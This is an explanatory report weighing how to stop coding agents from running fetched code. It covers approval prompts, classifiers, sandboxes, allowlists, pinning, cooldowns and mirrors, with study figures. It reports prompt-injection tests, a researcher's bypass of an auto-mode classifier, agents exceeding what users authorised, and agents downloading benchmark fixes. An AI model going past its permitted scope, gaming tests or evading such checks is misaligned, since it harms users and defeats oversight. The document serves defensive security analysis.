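In the charting task, there are six places to intervene between the stranger's server and the user's machine to stop the agent from running fetched code. A marketplace could reject a skill that downloads the setup script, the model could decline to run it, the shop owner could refuse permission, a classifier could block the command, the operating system could confine the script, or the network could block the download. Different people control these checks, and each relies on different information.

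### Review before installation

Marketplace reviewers can read every file in a skill before anyone installs it, and can reject a skill that tells agents to run an installer from the web. But they don't review what an agent finds elsewhere during a task, such as the chart template that the shop owner's agent found through a web tutorial. As with browser extensions, review also misses code that arrives later, such as a new version of a package the skill installs.

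Employers can run a similar review themselves. According to Claude Marketplaces, a site that covers add-ons for Claude, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plans can turn on automatic scanning of third-party skills and plugins. The scan runs when someone uploads or edits one, so, like a marketplace's review, it doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later.

### The model's training and instructions

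The model has more context than any other check on fetched code, because it can read the owner's request, the tutorial, the README and any package file it opens. Its vendor could train it to refuse to run fetched code.

Training can make a model very resistant to hostile text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto mode reduced Anthropic's figure to zero. But the attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud, so the results don't show how often a model would refuse an ordinary-looking download that its user seems to want.

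Instructions can help with package downloads, but only with the dangers they mention. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific advice about checking package names and sources. The models' detection of a hidden registry rose from 0% to 93%, but they never objected to a package version with a known security flaw.

A rule against running outside code is simpler than a list of dangers, and agents seem to follow simple limits well. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents often went beyond what the user was entitled to change. With a sentence added stating the limits, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, nobody was trying to trick the agents in those runs,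 and the limits covered whose files and jobs they could change, not what they could download.

A model also can't control code that it doesn't decide to run, such as the LiteLLM release that a launcher fetched on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. If a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill can retrain it to ignore the rule.

### Asking the user

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, who has the most at stake, but it usually shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

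Anthropic's August 2026 study measured how well people respond to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

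The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the shop owner would. But people also approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, which may be a sign of the same habit. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when a question is less frequent and easier to understand.

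Being careful in other ways doesn't seem to make developers much less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

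A ban that allowed exceptions with the user's approval would therefore depend on a weak check. Asking only about fetched code would reduce prompts and fatigue, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could explain the misses.

### A classifier in place of the user

In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Auto mode's performance didn't decline during long sessions.

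Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on the unseen attacks.

These results support using a classifier instead of asking the user about every command, but they are less informative about a ban on fetched code. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it reported results for dangerous commands in general, with no separate figure for fetched code. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas `pip install` followed by an unfamiliar name looks like normal work. However, a classifier with a strict rule about origin wouldn't need to recognise danger, because it could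 block every `curl | bash`, including the harmless ones.

Anthropic reported worse figures earlier, in its account of how it built auto mode. The classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. This would be a problem for any ban that users can lift by asking, because the classifier would have to determine whether a request like "set up this project" counts as permission to run fetched code.

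Independent tests found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested auto mode on requests that made the goal clear but not its limits, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets agents edit files in the project without a check. The classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that did reach it.

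Yang and colleagues used the same tasks to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In the original runs, the three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Most of these actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then submitted the same actions to the checkers again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

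| Product | Forbidden actions missed, limits unstated | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates in the first column probably overstate how often a classifier would miss a breach of a ban on fetched code, because the vendor would have stated the ban in advance. The second column is a better guide. With a clear rule, the checkers still missed between 8% and 26% of forbidden actions, though this column doesn't cover downloads either, and Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 forbidden actions.

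A more capable model may not fix this. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's checker a stronger model without stating the limits, it missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77 with the original model. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and identifying what users wanted. Both findings could be right, since a model that applies stated rules more accurately still can't reliably infer a rule nobody has stated.

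### Ten malicious downloads in 10,000

Miss rates are easier to interpret alongside the number of harmless downloads. Suppose a company's agents try to fetch and run code 10,000 times, and 10 of those attempts are malicious. Suppose also that people and the classifier catch the same share of these as they caught of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

| Check | Malicious attempts that run | Legitimate attempts stopped |
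|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Human review, refusing 3% of legitimate attempts | 8.6 | 300 |
| Classifier with 0.4% false alarms | 1.1 | 40 |
| Classifier with 5% false alarms | 1.1 | 500 |
| Total ban, perfectly enforced | 0 | 9,990 |

The 3% for human review is the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject, on the assumption that they would reject legitimate downloads equally often. The 0.4% is the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. Most of those actions probably fetched nothing, so the rate for downloads could be much higher. The 5% is an assumption to show the effect of a higher rate.

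On these figures, the classifier is better than human review on both counts if its false-alarm rate is low, but most of what it blocks would still be harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would block about 49 attempts, of which 9 would be malicious. At 5%, fewer than 2% of blocked attempts would be malicious. An employee who has seen dozens of false alarms may start overriding them without looking, which would recreate the problem with approval prompts.

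The actual number could also differ widely from the average of 1.1. If the ten malicious attempts were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got past the classifier, and a single success may be enough to steal a company's credentials. If all ten were copies of the same package, the classifier would probably treat them alike, so either all or none would run. An attacker can also buy the same product and keep adjusting a package until it passes.

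### Fixed checks before installation

A deterministic control always gives the same result for the same input. One example is a small program in the agent's harness that checks each package before installation. Bagmar and Saraf built one that verified names, sources and versions before any code ran, and it closed most of the gaps they had found in agents' own judgement. None of the four harnesses they tested came with such a check.

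*YUL* (2026) describes a check that acts even earlier, when an agent adds a package to a project's manifest. The check blocks nonexistent package names and outdated versions, whichever model the agent uses. Without it, agents chose an outdated version in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with a DeepSeek model.

Such checks enforce rules about known facts well, but they can't detect new malware under a legitimate name. The malicious LiteLLM release had the right name, came from the right registry and had no published flaw when the laptop fetched it. A rule that favours recent versions could even have led an agent to choose that release over the safe one before it.

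### The operating system

The operating system controls which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, so it can limit everything a script does, including any programs the script starts. It is less suited to enforcing a ban on fetched code, because a list of approved programs will usually include the Python interpreter, which can run fetched scripts.

A sandbox avoids this difficulty by limiting what code can do, whatever its origin, but the protection depends heavily on the settings. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it's on, commands can write only to certain folders, but they can still read most of the computer, including saved credentials that the user hasn't listed for protection. Like Copilot's firewall, the sandbox doesn't cover tool servers. On Windows, it works only if Claude Code runs inside a Linux environment.

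Some of the sandbox's options can make fetched code much less dangerous. The sandbox can give commands a placeholder instead of a real password or access token. A proxy outside the sandbox then substitutes the real value, but only in requests to addresses the user has approved. A malicious package that searched the machine for that credential would find only the placeholder.

Users can normally let a command that fails in Claude Code's sandbox run again outside it. Employers can turn this option off and stop Claude Code from starting if the sandbox isn't available.

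### The network

A network allowlist comes closest to a ban that software can enforce without evaluating the code. If the list is empty, the agent can't fetch anything, no matter what the model outputs or a web page contains. If the list contains only PyPI, the agent can install the charting package but can't download the setup script from a stranger's server.

An allowlist blocks unlisted sources but doesn't check what comes from listed ones. PyPI is on the "Common dependencies" list that OpenAI offers for Codex in the cloud, so an agent with that list could have installed the malicious LiteLLM release. The list might still have prevented the theft by blocking the upload, because the malware sent what it found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own but isn't on OpenAI's list.

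Broad lists of allowed sites also weaken this protection. Anthropic warns that if a site such as GitHub is allowed, an attacker can send stolen data there. The company's sandbox also checks only the name of the site a program requests and doesn't normally read encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

An employer can go further and let agents install packages only from an internal registry, which would work like an app store with the employer's security team as its reviewers. This would enforce a fairly broad ban on outside packages, as long as the team could keep up with what developers need.

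### Probabilistic checks and layered defence

Willison has long preferred fixed limits. When auto mode launched in March 2026, he was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections. After the August study, he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous ones. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose instructions made a further download look like a normal part of testing. He asked for more independent evidence.

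Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of network connections.

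An imperfect classifier may still be worth using if other defences remain. In auto mode, an injected instruction can do harm only if a scan of incoming text fails to stop it, the agent follows it and the classifier accepts the resulting command. A classifier can also take into account things that fixed rules can't, such as whether the user asked for a particular download. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent, as giving up some determinism in exchange for this flexibility.

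Adding layers of defense helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a classifier misses 11% of malicious downloads and a sandbox contains 90% of those, only about 1% do damage. But a package that looks ordinary could deceive the model, the classifier and the user for the same reason. A sandbox doesn't depend on how the package looks, so adding one to a classifier probably gives more protection than adding a second classifier.

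Codex and Claude Code combine sandboxing and automated review in different ways. Codex starts with its sandbox on, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it. In a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so safety there depends on the sandbox's limits.

Claude Code starts with the classifier on and the sandbox off. If the user also turns on the sandbox, Claude Code has the agent list the addresses each command needs. The classifier reviews the list, and the sandbox then blocks connections to any other address that isn't already allowed. The classifier's decision to allow an address is still probabilistic, but the sandbox enforces it deterministically.

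### Agents without a gatekeeper

Each of these checks depends on someone keeping it in place. An iPhone owner can't easily avoid Apple's rules, but people can run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer, with a model of their choice, and delete any rule they dislike. A commercial vendor can set defaults for its own agent but can't stop users from switching to another.

Many users have already weakened their protections. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips almost all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox.

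Users may have done this mainly because the prompts annoyed them. Anthropic collected its figures before it made auto mode the default, and auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on. A less intrusive check could prevent more harm than a stricter rule if it leads fewer people to turn off protection altogether. A ban that stopped most legitimate downloads would lead more people to turn it off.

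Employers can enforce a ban more easily than vendors because they control the computers and the network. They can require a sandbox and fix the allowlist in settings that staff can't change. But these settings apply to only one product, and a developer can still type a blocked command into an ordinary terminal. A company firewall covers every agent on the network, including open-source ones, but it usually can't distinguish an agent's download from a person's, so a strict firewall would also restrict programmers.

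Package registries have a wider reach because they can check or withdraw packages for all their users. When PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases, it protected everyone who had not yet downloaded them, including people whose agents had no safeguards. Registries could make fetched code safer, but they couldn't enforce a ban because they have no reliable way to detect that an agent is requesting a package and don't control code on other websites.

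Cloud hosts can completely enforce a ban on fetched code for the agents they run, as OpenAI does by default when it takes Codex offline after setup. A company that only rents out servers could block its customers' connections too, but enforcement would be harder because most customers expect to install whatever they like.

Regulators can act through any of these organisations. They could require commercial vendors to turn on a sandbox by default, or require hospitals and banks to restrict what their agents can download. They would have little control over a person running a modified open-source agent at home. Regulators could also require human approval for every download. Anthropic's configuration for customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, starts Claude Code in Manual mode, where a person approves most commands. But in Anthropic's study, human approval caught 13.6% of dangerous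 commands.

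## What would a ban cost, and what would narrower rules preserve?

People would be more likely to turn off a ban that often blocked their work. An agent fixing a bug in a project whose packages are already installed may never need to fetch code, but one setting up someone else's research software on an empty machine can hardly start without doing so.

### How often agents need new packages

Agents seem to rarely add packages when they work on established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency to the manifest in only 1.3%. The share that added one ranged from 0.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript to 6.1% for C#. On these figures, a middle ban, which forbids packages the agent picks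 itself, would interfere with about one pull request in 80.

The true share is probably higher. Singla and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests and counted about 24,000 additions by agents (45% of 53,277 dependency changes), while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain an elevenfold difference, so the two teams may have counted additions differently. Neither count includes packages that an agent installed to try something out and then removed. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid adding packages because they often struggle to install them.

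Agents can do well without a network if someone has prepared the machine. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agents worked in ready-made containers and could contact only their model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the 391 tasks it completed in all three coding tools tested, and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest. Liu and Han had to drop only eight of the 500 tasks for needing a public web service. On spreadsheet tasks, which are closer to the shop owner's work, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 87% to 89% offline.

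A fair test would give the same agents a network connection and compare the results, but this is difficult with benchmarks because their answers are online. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's own fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write documentation, also runs offline. In an earlier version, agents retrieved the original change in 31% of runs.

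Finding an existing fix is cheating in a benchmark, but a programmer who wants a bug fixed would welcome it. A broad ban would prevent the agent from looking up the fix, while a narrow one would still let it read the fix and write its own version. The offline scores therefore show that agents can manage without a network, but they don't measure how much a network would help.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much office work needs the live web. Three reviewers checked 369 tasks on a simulated desktop and agreed that 295 of them (80%) did not require any live public website, although some needed files downloaded beforehand. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents were free to install packages while writing software for solving logic problems, but none tried to. The researchers had also told them not to use the internet, which may be why.

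### Setting up unfamiliar software

Someone still has to prepare the machine, and people increasingly ask agents to do it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 pieces of published research software, with a fresh cloud machine for each. The agent had to install whatever was missing and get an experiment from the software's paper to run, which sometimes required graphics drivers or a custom Linux kernel. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51% of the tasks. Under a broad ban it would presumably have failed nearly all of them, because the machines started with none of the software the tasks required.

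A middle ban would also interrupt this work often, because projects tend to document their dependencies poorly. According to *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), research projects often depend on components that their manifests don't fully specify, and the gap appears only when the main program runs. Agents then have to find what is missing by trial and error. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) describes a setup agent that reads error messages and repairs its own work. Without the repair step, its success rate fell by 55 to 70 percentage points on three benchmarks. In some configurations in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), allowing ten attempts instead of one nearly doubled the share of projects that agents could install.

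However, most projects need this setup work once, not in every session. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that installs a project in stages, checks each stage, and returns to the last good one if something fails. It raised the success rate from 52.0% to 85.0% on one benchmark and from 46.3% to 70.4% on another. At the end, it replays the successful commands on a clean machine and saves them as a script. A person could review that script, and later sessions could start from the finished environment without fetching anything.

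### Code the model writes itself

The benefits of letting a model write code are separate from those of letting it download code. *NetAgent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for attacks in network traffic by writing programs that use a library of analysis functions. When the researchers made the agent call the same functions one at a time instead, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 26.57 points.

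*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports a similar speed advantage for robots. When playing tic-tac-toe and stacking objects, a model that chose each movement took about 10 to 11 times as long as a program that an agent had written and tested beforehand. An agent that wrote its code during the task took about five times as long as the finished program, which was roughly twice as fast as the model that chose each movement.

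*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that limiting agents to working through code clearly changed the cost of fixing bugs for Codex but not for Claude Code.

A narrow or middle ban would preserve all of these benefits, and so would a broad one that exempted model-written code.

| Reading of the ban | What users would lose | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Installers and repositories the agent finds and runs directly | Small in established projects, larger for people trying out new software |
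| Middle | Also packages that nobody listed | At least 1.3% of changes to established projects, and frequent interruptions during setup |
| Broad, with model-written code exempt | Also new installations of declared packages, and directions from web pages | Moderate on a prepared machine, prohibitive on an empty one |
| Broad, with no exemption | Also the model's own scripts | Nearly everything a coding agent does |

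The first row is the least certain, because none of these studies counts how often agents directly run a downloaded installer or a cloned repository. An agent can often avoid running such code. The shop owner's agent, for instance, could write its own chart instead of using the template.

### Pinning by hash

Several narrower rules would let agents keep fetching code while removing much of the danger. The simplest is to pin packages by hash. A project's lock file can store the hash of every package, and the package manager then rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a real lock file, because it lists package names and versions but no hashes.

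Pinning would have prevented many of the LiteLLM infections. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. It compared this with the package's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time.

Pinning also keeps a skill's review valid for longer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script named a package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version after the script had passed review, and the next run would install it. Reviewers could not have caught the malware because it did not exist yet. Pinning the package would have taken the script's developer almost no effort.

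Like a broad ban, though, pinning keeps a bad or outdated version in place until someone updates the lock file.

### Signed provenance

Provenance is a signed record of which build system produced a package and from which source code. It is most useful against an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package by hand. AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, points out that checking for provenance would have exposed the malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026. Those versions had none, unlike axios's normal releases.

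This check fails if the attacker gets inside the build system. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this happened in May to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. (SLSA is a framework for grading the security of software builds.) The attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automated workflow ran their code with the project's privileges. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later used. During the release, the planted code took a signing credential from the computer's memory and published 84 malicious package files, all with valid signatures that named the correct repository and workflow.

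Better build systems could prevent this attack. SLSA Level 3 requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or read the signing key, whereas npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Both workflow runs that published the malware ended in failure, so a simple alarm would also have helped. But even perfect provenance doesn't show whether the source code is safe. It would not have stopped the altered postmark-mcp, because the package's own developer added the malicious line.

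### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the package manager ignore any version published less than, say, a day ago. It relies on someone else finding malware in the meantime. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks between August 2025 and May 2026. A one-day wait would have blocked all five, because the malicious versions were available for 30 minutes for TanStack, 93 minutes for the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool, two to three hours for axios, four to five hours for the build tool Nx, and less than 24 hours for node-ipc.

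These were attacks on well-known software that many people watch. Koi reported the altered version of postmark-mcp about a week after it appeared, so a one-day wait would not have protected its users. According to the programme for an October talk at an Open Source Security Foundation conference (OpenSSF, 2026), nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be.

Package managers have adopted waiting periods quickly. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), pnpm and Yarn introduced them in September 2025 and npm followed in February 2026. AWS says pnpm now turns its waiting period on by default. Projects have been slower to adopt them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package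 updates. In the ten months after Dependabot gained a waiting period, 135 of the projects adopted it, and most of those chose seven days.

The security company Semgrep reports in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) that it introduced a one-week wait for its own developers with very little friction. It exempted internal packages and let developers add exceptions themselves. In *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, Sonatype accepts that waiting can help but objects that "a delay is not a strategy". Both companies sell security products, so neither is neutral.

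If everyone waited to install new versions, some malware would also take longer to find. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and FutureSearch's engineer noticed the attack only because the malware overwhelmed a laptop. Automated scanners would still check new versions during the wait, but fewer people would run the code and notice problems.

The more obvious cost is that a waiting period also delays security fixes. For many projects, a few days would add little to the existing delay. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, found that most of the delay in adopting a fix came before anyone had proposed the update. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, also skip the waiting period for security updates by default, according to PyPI.

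Skipping the waiting period to fix a known flaw can let in malicious code. AWS offers a sample script that finds npm packages with known flaws and installs the latest version of each with the waiting period turned off. If an attacker had just published a malicious version of one of those packages, the script would install it. AWS's sample for Python is safer because it requests the version that fixes the flaw. An agent can also turn off the waiting period by adding an option to its install command, so an employer would have to enforce it somewhere the agent can't change, such as an internal registry.

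### A mirror of approved packages

A curated mirror is a private copy of a registry, limited to approved packages, and a company could make it the only source its agents can use. Its usefulness depends on how many packages it holds. In Twist and Zhang's data, agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, and the 2,128 dependencies they added included 1,119 different packages. A list of the hundred most popular packages would leave out much of what agents choose. People could not realistically review every package either, since PyPI alone gains 700 to 800 new projects a day. A company could instead admit any version that had passed an automated scan and a waiting period, and have people review only the rest.

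SLSA describes a variant called a rebuilder, in which an independent organisation builds each package from its public source code on its own machines, and users install that copy. The TanStack malware would not have reached the rebuilt copies through the original project's cache, but malicious code in the source itself would still reach them.

### Fetching first, then working offline

Agents can fetch packages during a setup phase and then work offline, as Codex does in the cloud, and still get most of the benefit of those packages, as long as someone knows in advance which ones the task needs. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who wanted Codex to run a project's tests learned that the install command had to go in the setup script. In June 2025, OpenAI added optional internet access for the work phase, which its chief executive,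 Sam Altman, said involved "complex tradeoffs" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

An agent that discovers a missing package during a task could propose adding it to the setup script and wait for someone to approve the change. This is slower than installing the package immediately, but the approver sees a specific request, and the package stays available for later tasks.

OpenAI removes a project's secrets before the agent starts, but a malicious package installed during setup could run while both the secrets and the network are available. The setup phase therefore needs its own protection, such as pinning or a waiting period.

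### Running anything where there is little to steal

Another option is to let the agent fetch and run any code on a machine that holds nothing valuable. E2B rents out disposable cloud sandboxes with Codex already installed. Code in the sandbox can't reach the user's computer or the files and credentials stored there, but by default it can contact the internet.

Keeping credentials out of a sandbox is harder than it sounds. E2B instructs users to pass their OpenAI key into the sandbox so that Codex can reach its model, and a malicious package there could try to steal it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the Codex credentials. For its hosted agents, OpenAI advises customers to keep secrets in a vault, so the real values stay outside the sandbox.

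### One bad release and one urgent patch

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of a popular charting package at 10:00, the shop owner's agent tries to install the package at 11:00, and the registry removes the malicious version at 12:30. Suppose instead that the 10:00 release is genuine and fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

| Rule | Malicious version | Urgent patch |
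|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Installs | Installs |
| Middle ban | Blocked, unless the manifest lists the package and allows new versions | Installs if the manifest lists the package and allows new versions |
| Broad ban | Blocked | Waits until someone accepts it |
| Pinning by hash | Blocked if the project has already pinned an older version | Waits until someone updates the lock file |
| Signed provenance | Blocked if the attacker uploaded it by hand, installs if the attacker controlled the build system | Installs |
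| One-day wait | Blocked | Waits a day, unless exempt |
| Approved mirror | Blocked, unless the mirror copies new versions automatically | Waits for approval |
| Setup phase, then offline | Blocked if setup finished before 10:00 | Waits until setup runs again |
| Sandbox without credentials | Installs, but finds few secrets to steal | Installs |

Most rules that reliably stop the malicious version also delay the patch, because they work by keeping software unchanged. The best way around this is to identify the patch by something other than its age, such as a public security advisory. A one-day wait with an exception for the exact version named in the advisory would stop the malicious version without delaying the patch, unless the attacker could also get a false advisory published.

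How often an agent installs packages also affects the risk. A programmer who updates a package once a week, at a random time, has about a 1.5% chance of doing so in a particular two-and-a-half-hour window. An agent that builds a fresh environment every hour and always takes the newest version is certain to hit that window. Disposable machines therefore make pinning more important, even though they hold less for malware to steal.

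The sandbox does not keep the bad version out. Malware could still alter the sales chart or add a harmful line to a program the agent is writing, and the damage would still be in the finished work when it left the sandbox.

### Does containment make a ban unnecessary?

The case for relying on containment is that where code comes from hardly matters if it can't reach anything valuable. The agent can then install any package or try any repository. Containment also limits harm from the model's own mistakes and from malicious code in approved packages, neither of which a ban addresses. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in isolated cloud machines partly because setup agents make it easier to run unsafe research code.

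The usual objection to containment is that it removes access useful agents need. An agent that answers email needs the mailbox, and one that publishes a website needs permission to change it. Even setup can require credentials; *SWE-rebench V2* lists private registries among the common causes of failure. According to Help Net Security, Noma Security found that half of the tool servers that can send data out also handle untrusted input and sensitive data. That combination makes a data leak possible, but it also makes many of these servers useful.

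A vault only partly addresses this objection. It stops malware from copying a password, but code in the sandbox may still be able to use the password through the vault until the task ends. If the agent is allowed to publish to the company's website, a malicious package running alongside it might publish there too.

A better answer is to ban fetched code only in the environment that holds the credentials. A separate environment with no credentials could fetch and run any outside code, and pass on only finished files. The separate environment could make the shop owner's chart, and the one with credentials could email it. This works well when the results are easy to check, as a chart is. It works badly when the results are themselves programs, because running them in the environment with credentials would bring the outside code back in. It also fails when the fetched code needs direct access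 to a live account.

### Four settings

A developer's laptop often holds both credentials and unfamiliar code. The work is varied, so a middle or broad ban would often interrupt it and make developers less productive. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, which asks for approval less often, produce about 25% more pull requests, though these customers may also differ from others in other ways. A lock file and a waiting period take little effort after the initial setup. A sandbox takes more effort but also limits the damage from malware that gets past both. A narrow ban would also cause fairly little disruption, because most packages a developer needs are in a registry.

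A ban would block the most useful work and prevent the least harm on disposable cloud machines. People use these machines to try unfamiliar software and can delete the whole machine afterwards. The main things left to protect are any keys the user has passed in, the work the machine produces, and other people's computers, which malware might attack from it. Restricting outgoing connections protects the keys and other people's computers more directly than a ban does.

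Containment is weakest in a consumer's browser, because the agent usually works inside the user's signed-in accounts. But a browser agent seldom needs to install packages to buy groceries or fill in a form, so consumers would lose little from a ban on fetched code. The ban would also protect them less than it would protect developers, since an attacker can do a lot of harm with only the instructions on a web page. Lock files and mirrors are of little use to someone who doesn't know what a package is, so any protection has to come from the browser or the agent's vendor.

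Hospitals and power utilities could suffer the most harm, some of it irreversible. Much of the work on their critical systems is repetitive, so staff can approve the necessary software in advance. A broad ban or a small mirror might therefore be workable. An agent could write and test a program on a separate machine, and engineers could then approve a fixed version that runs without a model, as the robots in *PyRUA-REAL* did. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

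The main danger of a ban in a hospital is that a patch arriving on a Friday night could be delayed because nobody is available to approve it. A hospital that blocks fetched code would need someone on call with the authority to let a fix through. Its researchers may need unfamiliar software far more often than ward staff do, and could run it on disposable machines that hold no patient records.
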